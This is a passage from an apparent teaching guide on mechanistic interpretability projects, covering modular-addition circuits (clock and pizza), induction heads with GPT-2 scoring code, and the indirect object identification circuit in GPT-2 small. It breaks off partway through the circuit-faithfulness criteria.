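All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer, much as a pair of opposite slices would. Finding the line requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The logits are then

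$$\Big|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The pizza differs from the clock in the first factor. Modulo 7 at frequency 1, the pairs (4, 4), (0, 1), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all add up to 1. A clock gives the right answer a logit of 1 for every pair, while a pizza gives it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. The last logit is the smallest because 2 and 6 lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

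Zhong and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer's behavior matched the clock algorithm, while a transformer whose fixed attention could only average its inputs matched the pizza algorithm. When they reduced the second network's embedding to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. The network was right on 33% of pairs with one circle and 91% with three, because each circle works poorly for numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on it, and the other circles compensate.

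McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both circuits carry out the same, more general algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says that remainders for moduli without common factors determine a number. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

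A frequency can act like a remainder. Modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds identically to numbers that are six apart, because 11 × 6 = 66 is a full turn. Its response therefore depends only on the remainder modulo 6. Modulo 113, a neuron with frequency 14 responds almost identically to numbers that are eight apart, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and combining the frequencies leaves only one.

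This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that with $m$ randomly chosen frequencies of equal weight, every wrong answer scores more than $\delta m$ below the right one with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. This agrees with the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. McCracken and colleagues confirmed that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

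McCracken and colleagues also found that first-layer neurons receive a sum of one wave in $a$ and one in $b$, whereas Nanda and colleagues describe neurons with products of the two. The measurements needn't conflict, because McCracken and colleagues fit the input to the ReLU and Nanda and colleagues fit its output, and applying a ReLU to a sum of waves creates products.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that clocks don't occur naturally. They collected the inputs to all neurons of one frequency and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. In Zhong and colleagues' published clock network, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints do in the pizza algorithm. Only a network that received the two embeddings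 side by side, without attention, needed four components, and its points formed a torus.

This is good evidence that the networks have more in common than their names suggest, but "the same algorithm" is too strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared the two kinds of transformer on gradient symmetricity, one of the tests Zhong and colleagues proposed, and reported a "very strong difference" in their table. They trained their networks on 90% of the pairs modulo 59, with a weight decay of at most 0.000025 in the transformers, so the result may not carry over to a network that groks under strong weight decay.

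The numbers that Nanda and colleagues published point in both directions. If a head gives attention $A$ to $a$ and $1-A$ to $b$, with values $v_a$ and $v_b$, its output is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v_a + v_b) + (A - \tfrac{1}{2})(v_a - v_b)$$

The left-hand term is the pizza's average. In the right-hand term, $A$ varies with $a$ and $b$ like a wave, so the term contains the products that a clock needs. In the main network, one head produces these products for frequency 35 and another for frequency 52. The other two heads write nearly the same vectors as each other and their attention weights add to one, so the products cancel and only the sum $v_a + v_b$ remains. Frequencies 14, 41 and 42 therefore seem to reach the neurons without any product, as in a pizza.

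Yet the clock formula explains 95% of the variance in this network's logits. In an ideal pizza network, the formula could explain at most $8/\pi^2$, or 81%. The neurons apparently remove much of the dependence on $a-b$, and it isn't clear how.

### Testing between the accounts

Several measurements separate an ideal clock from an ideal pizza:

| Measurement | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right answer | Same for every $a-b$ | Small when $a$ and $b$ lie opposite each other |
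| Distance irrelevance | 0.4 to 1 (0.85 in the published example) | 0 to 0.4 (0.17) |
| Gradient symmetricity | Low (33%) | Near 100% (99%) |
| Inputs to the neurons of one frequency, first two components | Ring | Filled disc |
| Accuracy with attention fixed at ½ and ½ | Collapses | Survives |

The student computes distance irrelevance from the logit of the right answer for all pairs. They find its standard deviation separately for each value of $a-b$, average these, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. Zhong and colleagues use a low distance irrelevance to identify a pizza and a high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that neither measure always separates the two kinds of transformer.

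The last row follows from the formula for a head's output and is the only intervention in the table. The student overwrites the attention weights with a hook and changes nothing else. If accuracy stays high, the network doesn't need the products. A collapse in accuracy is harder to interpret, because later weights may have adapted to a term that only contributes a correction.

A network can mix the clock and pizza methods, so it is better to test each frequency separately by keeping only its circle in the embedding. `split_logits` doesn't work for this test because it keeps only waves in $a+b$, which would delete any dependence on $a-b$ and make every pizza look like a clock.

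These tests can't rule out the remainder account, because it is compatible with both circuits. But the account predicts that networks will disproportionately use frequencies that share a factor with the modulus, when such frequencies exist. McCracken and colleagues observed this pattern modulo 66, and a student can look for it with another composite modulus.

### Extensions

A new modulus requires the fewest changes to the code, but the training settings don't always transfer:

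| Modulus | Pairs in a 30% split | What Nanda and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 843 | No generalisation at a weight decay of 1, grokking at 5 |
| 109 | 3,564 | Same behaviour as 113 |
| 401 | 48,240 | Immediate generalisation at every weight decay they tried |

With modulus 401, the network never generalised when trained on 5% or 10% of the pairs, but it generalised at once when trained on 20%. It may grok at some fractions between 10% and 20%, and finding that range would be a small but new result.

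Multiplication is a better test of whether a student understands the method. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For example, 9 = 3² and 27 = 3³, and 9 × 27 gives 17, which is 3⁵. Nguyen trained Nanda and colleagues' network on multiplication with the same settings. A Fourier transform of the embedding in numerical order showed no structure. After he sorted the numbers by exponent, four frequencies stood out (2, 8, 47 and 56). The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread and close to 1 when a few frequencies dominate, rose from 0.07 to 0.58. Of the 512 neurons, 496 had over 85% of their energy at one frequency.

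This is less surprising than it sounds. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that, when every number is an arbitrary token, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo $p$ is the same task as adding modulo $p-1$ with the names changed. A network that adds modulo 112 with waves must therefore multiply modulo 113 with waves. Nguyen's result shows how an analysis in the wrong order can hide a simple algorithm.

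His paper still leaves a student plenty to do. It reports no ablations, so it doesn't show whether the network depends on the four frequencies. A student could find out in an afternoon by sorting the logits by exponent and computing the restricted and excluded losses with $P = 112$. The paper also states, without giving the data, that about 80% of seeds use this mechanism, and a team could find out what the others do. Three of the four frequencies share a factor with 112, as the remainder account would predict, but so do 32 of the 56 possible frequencies, and a random choice of four would include at least three such frequencies 42% of the time. Showing a real preference would take many seeds.

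Another option is to change the architecture. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tests whether a network skips the memorisation phase when its design leaves it less freedom to memorise. It uses the same modulus and a 30% split.

Permutations are a much harder extension. The 120 ways of ordering five objects give 14,400 pairs, so training takes about as much compute as for modular addition. But the order of the two inputs matters, and the analysis requires group theory, so this extension suits only a team that already knows it. The published explanations also differ. McCracken and colleagues report that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the rotation account to permutation groups. Stander and colleagues (2024) then examined networks trained under identical conditions and found circuits built on cosets instead. Cosets are the classes into which a smaller group divides a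 larger one. For example, the group {0, 3} divides the numbers modulo 6 into {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

For most teams, the best extension is to train a network with the original settings and run the clock and pizza tests on each of its frequencies. ARENA has published full solutions for the basic analysis, whereas the tests address a question that published evidence hasn't settled. The tests also reuse the trained network and take almost no computing time.

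## Induction heads

In their 2021 framework paper, Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads in two-layer attention-only transformers continue a sequence A B … A with B. Olsson and colleagues then looked for these heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

For its project, a team can either find induction heads in a model that someone else has trained, or train small models and record when the heads appear.

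### How two heads continue a pattern

In the sequence "red cat blue dog red", where each word is one token, "cat" follows the first "red", so an induction head should predict "cat" after the second.

A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds each token's predecessor to the residual stream. The induction head computes its keys from these additions and its query from the current token. If a match is worth 6 points, the scores for the last "red" are:

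| Position | Token | Predecessor, added by the first head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | – | 0 |
| 2 | cat | red | 6 |
| 3 | blue | cat | 0 |
| 4 | dog | blue | 0 |
| 5 | red | dog | 0 |

After the softmax, position 2 has a weight of $e^6/(e^6+4)$, or 0.99. The output-value part of the induction head then copies "cat" from that position and raises the logit for "cat".

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the output of one head changes the keys of another. (In Q-composition it changes the queries, and in V-composition the values.) If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, written as a vector with a single 1, the important part of the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

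$$(W_E t_i)^T\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E\, t_{j-1}$$

An induction head attends strongly to position $j$ when the current token equals the token before $j$. The token at $j$ hardly affects where the head attends, but it determines what the head copies.

A single attention layer can't do this, because its scores depend only on the two tokens being compared and their positions. In "blue cat red dog red", the right answer is "dog". "Cat" and "dog" are still at positions 2 and 4, so their scores from the last "red" are the same as before. Each head therefore splits its attention between them in the same proportion in both sequences, although the right answers differ. One-layer models can still copy more crudely, by attending to earlier tokens that often follow the current one in the training data. In one such model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads did a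 significant amount of copying.

GPT-2 may also use a second method. An earlier head at the last "red" attends to the first "red" and copies its position, 1. The induction head shifts this by one and attends to position 2. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of this method in GPT-2. Their own models can't use it because, unlike GPT-2, they don't add position information to the residual stream.

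### Finding the heads in a trained model

The standard test is a sequence of $L$ random tokens followed by an exact copy. The first copy is unpredictable, so with GPT-2's vocabulary no model can have an average loss below ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8 nats on it. GPT-2's loss will be higher than this because it was trained on ordinary text. On the second copy, the loss should fall sharply. A loss of 1 nat, for example, means a typical probability of 37% for the right token, compared with 0.002% for random guessing.

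At position $i$ in the second copy, the same token occurred at $i-L$, and the token that followed it is at $i-L+1$. The induction score of a head is its average attention to that position:

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()

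L, batch = 50, 10
first = torch.randint(0, 50_256, (batch, L))
start = torch.full((batch, 1), 50_256)          # beginning-of-text marker
tokens = torch.cat([start, first, first], dim=1)
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)

logp = logits[:, :-1].log_softmax(-1)
loss = -logp.gather(-1, tokens[:, 1:, None])[..., 0].mean(0)
print(loss[:L].mean(), loss[L + 1:].mean())     # first copy, second copy

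scores = torch.stack([
    cache[f"blocks.{i}.attn.hook_pattern"]      # (batch, head, query, key)
    .diagonal(1 - L, dim1=-2, dim2=-1)[..., 2:].mean((0, -1))
    for i in range(12)])                        # (layer, head)
```

The second average leaves out the first token of the second copy, because the model can't predict that a repetition is about to start. Including it would add at least 0.2 nats at $L = 50$. The `2:` removes two queries that belong to the first copy.

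A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.01, and a perfect induction head scores 1. In GPT-2 small, head 5 of layer 5 and head 9 of layer 6 should be among the heads with high scores. Both are also part of the name-prediction circuit described in the next section. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, used the published criterion to search GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models for induction heads, and found likely ones mostly from the middle layers onwards. He reported this in a comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues.

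An induction head must attend to the right position and also raise the logit of the token it attends to. To measure the second property, Olsson and colleagues convert a head's output directly into logits, subtract the mean and keep the positive values. They then compute the attended token's share of the total and rescale it to run from −1 to 1. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that attend to the right position but have a negative copying score, so they would look like induction heads to someone who checked only an attention plot.

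### Ablating the heads and checking the weights

The student then ablates the best heads and measures the loss on the second copy. GPT-2 small has several induction heads that can compensate for one another, so it is better to ablate the top one, two, four and eight heads and plot the loss each time. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers provides a control.

The type of ablation also matters. Olsson and colleagues mainly used a pattern-preserving ablation. They ran the model once to record all attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero while keeping the recorded weights. This measures how much the induction head contributes through its output, but it misses the main effect of the previous-token head, which is on where the induction head attends. To see that effect, a student has to let the attention weights in later layers change.

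Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the mechanism more directly in a two-layer attention-only model. He replaced each head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, so the simple account leaves out part of what this head does. Accounting for matches of two tokens in a row, such as A B C … A B, recovered another 10 percentage points.

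The weights provide a check that doesn't depend on the test sequences. The matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives the effect of every attended token on every logit. It has about 2.5 billion entries, but its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the 64 × 64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, so a laptop can compute them easily. For a copying head, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values should be close to 1. The student can do the same for the matching matrix, $W_E^T W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E$. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, all the induction heads scored high on both measures. They consider a high score strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

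This shortcut works for eigenvalues because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, but it doesn't work for norms. If $A = (1\;\;1)$ and $B = (1\;\;{-1})^T$, then $AB = 0$ while $BA$ has norm 2. Elhage and colleagues made this mistake when they measured how strongly the heads compose, and later published a correction. The corrected diagram shows that two of their induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

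The weight check is clearest in a two-layer attention-only model. In GPT-2, MLP layers change the residual stream between the two heads, and a head that uses copied positions may lack a large matching term. Anthropic's published exercises in writing attention head weights by hand are good preparation for this part.

### Mistakes in scoring

It is easy to measure attention to the wrong position, partly because the published definition is confusing. Since a correction in September 2022, Olsson and colleagues have defined prefix matching as attention to tokens "followed by the current and/or recent tokens", which taken literally means position $i-L-1$. The next sentence of their paper and the mechanism itself both require attention to the token *after* the earlier copy, at $i-L+1$. GPT-2 small also has heads that attend to the earlier copy itself, and measuring attention to $i-L$ finds those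 instead.

A head can also score well on one example for the wrong reason. On a repeated English sentence, it may attend to "cat" because of grammar. On random tokens with a fixed $L$, a head that always attends 49 positions back would get a perfect score. Using several values of $L$ rules this out. However, uniformly random tokens tend to confuse Google's Gemma model, according to a notebook for Penzai, another software library. Olsson and colleagues excluded the most and least common tokens from their tests.

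Induction scores are harder to interpret when the prompt contains more than two copies of a sequence. Saanum (2025) repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times and found that the induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model, differed in how they distributed attention across the copies. A score that counts only attention to the most recent copy would miss heads that attend to earlier ones.

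### The sudden change in training

For the training project, a student needs a measure of in-context learning, which here means that a model predicts later tokens better because it has more text to use. Olsson and colleagues define the in-context learning score as

$$\text{score} = \text{loss at token 500} - \text{loss at token 50}$$

averaged over many texts. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short period early in training, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. The training loss also showed a small bump as the induction heads formed. None of this happened in ordinary one-layer models.

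The paper's main text puts the change between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, while its details for the small models put it between about 1 and 3 billion. The target for a replication with other data and another architecture should therefore be the order of events rather than an exact token count.

The 34 models, each trained once, belong to four series:

- attention-only models with one to six layers
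- models of the same depths with MLP layers
- six larger models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters
- models with a changed attention mechanism, and ordinary models for comparison

Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots of each small model, one every 50 steps. For the larger models they had only 14 or 15, with the number of steps doubling each time, so only about one snapshot falls within the change. With so few points, two curves can seem to rise together even if one rose well before the other.

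The score can also mislead because it is a difference between two losses. Suppose a model has a loss of 4.0 at token 50 and 3.6 at token 500. If an ablation raises these to 4.3 and 3.8, the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.5, even though the model is worse at both positions. Olsson and colleagues saw this when they ablated most heads other than induction heads. A student should plot both losses as well as the score.

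### Six lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues use these models to argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They rate each line of evidence for that claim separately:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
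| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
| The same heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The mechanism explains why they should help | Weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |

In the architecture experiment, they gave each head a trainable number $\alpha$ that mixes the previous token's key into the current one:

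$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, a single head can access the preceding token without a previous-token head. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models and appeared earlier in training in two-layer models. This is better evidence than induction heads and in-context learning appearing at the same time, because the researchers made induction heads easier to form and in-context learning changed as a result.

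The ablation evidence is even stronger for attention-only models. In these models, only attention heads can carry information from earlier tokens, and their effects on the logits nearly add up when the attention weights are frozen. Almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. With MLP layers, the effects no longer add up this way, because a neuron may activate only when it receives the outputs of two heads together, or may stop working when an ablation shifts its input.

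The researchers had no ablations for the larger models, but they found induction heads there that also matched more abstract patterns. One matched words across English, French and German. Another was tested on lines such as "April frog" and "blue cherry", each labelled with a category number, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines from the right category. But a few examples can't show how much of a model's in-context learning these heads explain.

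The most serious alternative explanation is that the models learn to combine heads in general at this point. Induction heads would then be only one result, and other combinations of heads could explain much of the improvement in a large model.

### Later tests

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that ablating an induction head in a finished model lets a student conclude that an ability now depends on the head, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Testing that requires intervening during training.

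In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh and colleagues held chosen activations fixed while small transformers learned to pick the right label from examples in their context. They traced the sudden drop in loss to several interacting parts of the circuit, which explains why the drop can look like a single event. The finished networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The same heads had helped directly earlier in training, which an ablation at the end would not have shown.

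The induction mechanism can do more than literal copying. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on data from random Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current one. Copying a single earlier example isn't enough to predict well on this data. If A has been followed by B three times and by C once, a good prediction gives B a probability of about three quarters. The transformers first learned how often each token occurred in the sequence and later switched abruptly to counting pairs. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also traces a circuit of this kind, in which one layer builds pairs of successive states and the next selects those that match.

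The broad claim looks weaker in larger models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task a set of examples demonstrates. In few-shot learning, where a model infers a task from a handful of examples, the function-vector heads mattered more, especially in larger models. Many of them had begun as induction heads during training. This doesn't directly contradict Olsson and colleagues, who measured loss at different positions in ordinary text, but it means a good in-context learning score shouldn't be taken as an explanation of few-shot learning.

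In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that some heads copy tokens one by one, while others copy the meaning of whole words. When they ablated the 32 strongest token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b, the model paraphrased a sentence instead of repeating it, for instance changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Random tokens have no meaning to copy, so the repeated-sequence test detects only the token-copying heads.

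The heads can also change after they form. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion total or active parameters. Induction appeared at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, at about 10 billion in OLMo 1B, and by the first published checkpoint, at 20 billion, in OLMoE. Some of the strongest early heads then lost the behaviour. In OLMoE, the top two scored 165 and 156 times the baseline when induction first appeared, but only 3 and 1 times the baseline at the end. A student who picks the best heads in the final model and traces them backwards will miss such heads. Finding them requires scoring every head at every checkpoint.

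The trigger for the change remains unclear. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that induction heads continued to develop when the researchers masked 95% of the training samples in a window around the transition, and that the most influential samples were spread evenly over training. The paper attributes the change to steady accumulation. This is plausible, but the masking window covered only 100 steps after 1,400 steps of ordinary training, so the model may already have been close to the transition.

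### Running the training project

Training one of the original two-layer attention-only models would take a lot of compute for a student project. The model has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, and it is trained on about 10 billion tokens. This takes roughly $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or 11 hours on a GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second. The laptop assumed in the grokking section would need more than a year. Storing 200 snapshots would take about 84 GB, so it is better to compute the scores during training and save only a few snapshots.

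The project needs much less compute with synthetic data. A two-layer attention-only model with 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens can process 10,000 batches of 128 64-token sequences in about an hour on the same laptop. The score based on tokens 500 and 50 can't be computed on such short sequences, so the student compares the losses on the first and second copies instead.

The repeated block should vary in length so that a model can't predict the next letter from position alone. *Using mechanistic interpretability to find in-distribution failure in toy transformers* used training sequences made of four copies of a six-letter block. After the first copy, the next letter is always the one five positions before the current letter, so a single layer could in principle predict it from position alone. The models in that post also learned to avoid predicting a letter that had just appeared.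 On sequences that repeated a letter twice in a row, the two-layer model's loss rose from 1.40 to 2.31. A low average loss therefore doesn't show that a model has learned only induction.

Students who use Pythia's public checkpoints don't have to train a model, but they can see little of how induction heads form. The period from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, when the heads form, runs from about step 1,200 to step 2,400 at about 2.1 million tokens per step, and Pythia has only one checkpoint in that range, at step 2,000.

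The two projects differ mainly in the time before the first result:

| | Finding the heads | Training small models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Minutes on a laptop | About an hour per synthetic run, or half a day on a fast GPU for an original small model |
| First useful result | Within days | After one to three weeks, including failed runs |
| Number to reach | Loss far below 10.8 nats on the second copy, and high-scoring heads whose removal raises it | An abrupt fall in loss as induction scores rise, absent in an ordinary one-layer model |
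| Main risk | The solution is already public | The data allow a shortcut, or the snapshots miss the change |

ziyuewang25, in *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, reports spending about eight hours on the first project, mostly on ARENA's material. That is one learner's experience, but it suggests that the search alone is too small for a term. A team can do it in the first two weeks and use the same scoring code in its own training runs.

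The smeared-key experiment is the best next step. It requires one extra parameter per head and has a clear prediction: the fall in loss should appear in a one-layer model with smeared keys but not in an ordinary one. Teams should train at least five seeds of each, because the result may depend on the random starting weights. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that these weights determined which of three competing induction circuits won in a three-layer model, though that model was restricted so that its weights could change in only seven directions.

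Students who have time left can vary the context length. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length in their simplified model, so doubling the length should make the head take about four times as long to emerge. It isn't known whether this holds in an ordinary two-layer transformer trained on blocks of varying length, but a team could find out with a few dozen short runs.

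## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", its indirect object. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small completes such sentences mostly with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes.

The model is very good at this task. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

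### From the repeated name to the answer

The circuit detects which name occurs twice, suppresses attention to that name, and copies the other one. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads numbered from 0.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the token before "went" was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
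| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Read the signal from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from John |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise her logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower her logit |
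| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The induction heads find "went" by the mechanism described in the previous section, but here their output gives later heads the position of the first "John". The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) copy this information to the last position, where it changes the name movers' queries. The name movers then put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary".

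The S-inhibition heads send two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with ones recorded on altered prompts. With random names in the same places, only the position signal was correct, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the names in the first clause were swapped, only the name signal was correct, and the difference fell to −0.99. The position signal therefore matters more than the name signal. A team can repeat this experiment once it has found the four heads.

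### Tracing the heads back from the answer

The student starts by building the prompts. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, each with the names in both orders, and filled them with random names, places and objects. Every name must be a single token, or the positions won't line up between prompts.

The student then has to choose the corrupted prompts. Wang and colleagues used "ABC" prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". These remove all information about which name is repeated. A common alternative changes only the second "John" to "Mary", which reverses the right answer but keeps both names. ABC prompts are the right choice for matching the published circuit. Swapping the name gives a larger change in logit difference and suits a first patching sweep.

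Before looking at any heads, the student should measure the mean logit difference. If individual differences are roughly normally distributed, the 99.3% figure implies a standard deviation of about 1.45. The mean over 500 prompts should then fall within 0.13 of 3.56 about 95% of the time. A much larger gap usually comes from a wrong token or a missing space, though using only one template can also shift the mean.

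The student can first examine the heads with direct logit attribution, which needs only a single run. The student applies the formula from the software section, in the version that fits the loaded weights, to each head's output at "to". A head that adds 1.5 to Mary's logit and 0.3 to John's contributes 1.2 to the logit difference. The method should pick out the name movers and negative name movers, but it misses the S-inhibition heads almost entirely because they affect the answer indirectly, by changing where later heads attend.

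Activation patching also measures these indirect effects. The student patches the residual stream at each layer and position, using the prompt pair that differs in the second name. If the published circuit is right, the important position should move from the second "John" to the final "to" around layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are. Patching individual heads then narrows the candidates, but it doesn't show which later heads depend on them.

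Path patching answers that question by changing only the route from a sender to a receiver. To find out whether 8.6 affects the queries of 9.9, the student:

1. runs the original prompt and its ABC version and stores the activations
2. runs the original prompt again with every attention head fixed at its stored output, except 8.6, which gets its output from the ABC run, and records the resulting query of 9.9
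3. runs the original prompt once more with only that query replaced, lets everything downstream recompute, and measures the logit difference.

Step 2 recomputes the MLP layers, so the route can pass through them but not through other heads. If the logit difference falls, the student can conclude that head 8.6 helps direct head 9.9's attention. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the student can read the logit difference directly from step 2.

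Wang and colleagues worked backwards in this way. Patching the paths to the logits revealed the three name movers and the two negative ones. Patching the paths to the name movers' queries revealed the S-inhibition heads, and patching the paths to those heads' values revealed heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9. They then found heads 2.2 and 4.11 by patching the paths to the induction heads' keys. At each stage, the student has to choose whether to follow queries, keys or values, and how large an effect must be to count.

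The replication requires only modest computing power. Running GPT-2 small on a 15-token prompt takes about 4 billion operations. A sweep over 144 heads with 200 prompts and two runs per head takes about 35 minutes on the laptop assumed in the grokking section.

After each sweep, the student should check what the new heads do. To test the name movers, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at a name's position through each head's output-value matrix and then the unembedding, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

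### How the method changes which heads appear

Zhang and Nanda repeated the search with ordinary activation patching and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they found both negative name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, but only one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three name movers in almost every variant.

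Patching also missed head 11.10, a negative head, when the metric was probability instead of logit difference. The right name had a probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompts, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Detecting a negative head required a fall of 0.027, almost to zero, and 11.10 didn't lower the probability that far. Adding random noise to the second name's embedding made head 0.10 appear harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found it helpful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the early layers in ways that real text doesn't, and they recommend replacing names and measuring the logit difference.

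A student who doesn't find two of the name movers may therefore have correct code but an unsuitable corruption, so it is worth trying a second corruption before looking for a bug.

### Backup and negative name movers

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Someone who ablated the heads one at a time could easily conclude that they hardly matter, even though they contribute more to the answer than any other heads.

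Part of the compensation came from the eight backup name movers. The negative name movers also became less negative, and head 10.7 began to help. Wang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that GPT-2 may have learned to compensate because its training used dropout.

The backup class is mixed. Four of its eight heads behave like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads outside the other classes that had the largest effects after the ablation. They report that the exact choice makes little difference, so a student whose list differs by a head or two hasn't failed.

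Their appendix contains another example of compensation. The logit difference of the 26-head circuit falls from 2.62 to 2.26 when they remove head 9.9, and to 1.91 when they also remove head 10.0. Removing the third name mover, head 9.6, then raises it to 2.11.

The negative name movers cause the opposite problem, because removing them makes the circuit look better. Removing head 11.10 raises the circuit's logit difference by 0.51, removing 10.7 raises it by 0.65, and removing both raises it by 1.45, more than the sum of the separate effects. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident, since confident mistakes incur a high loss in training. To reveal such interactions, a team should remove heads individually and as a class, and repeat the direct attribution after each ablation.

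### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablate every head outside it, with a separate average over ABC prompts for each template and position. They leave the MLP layers alone. Let $F(C)$ be the mean logit difference that remains when only the heads in circuit $C$ work normally, and $F(M)$ the full model's. The three criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
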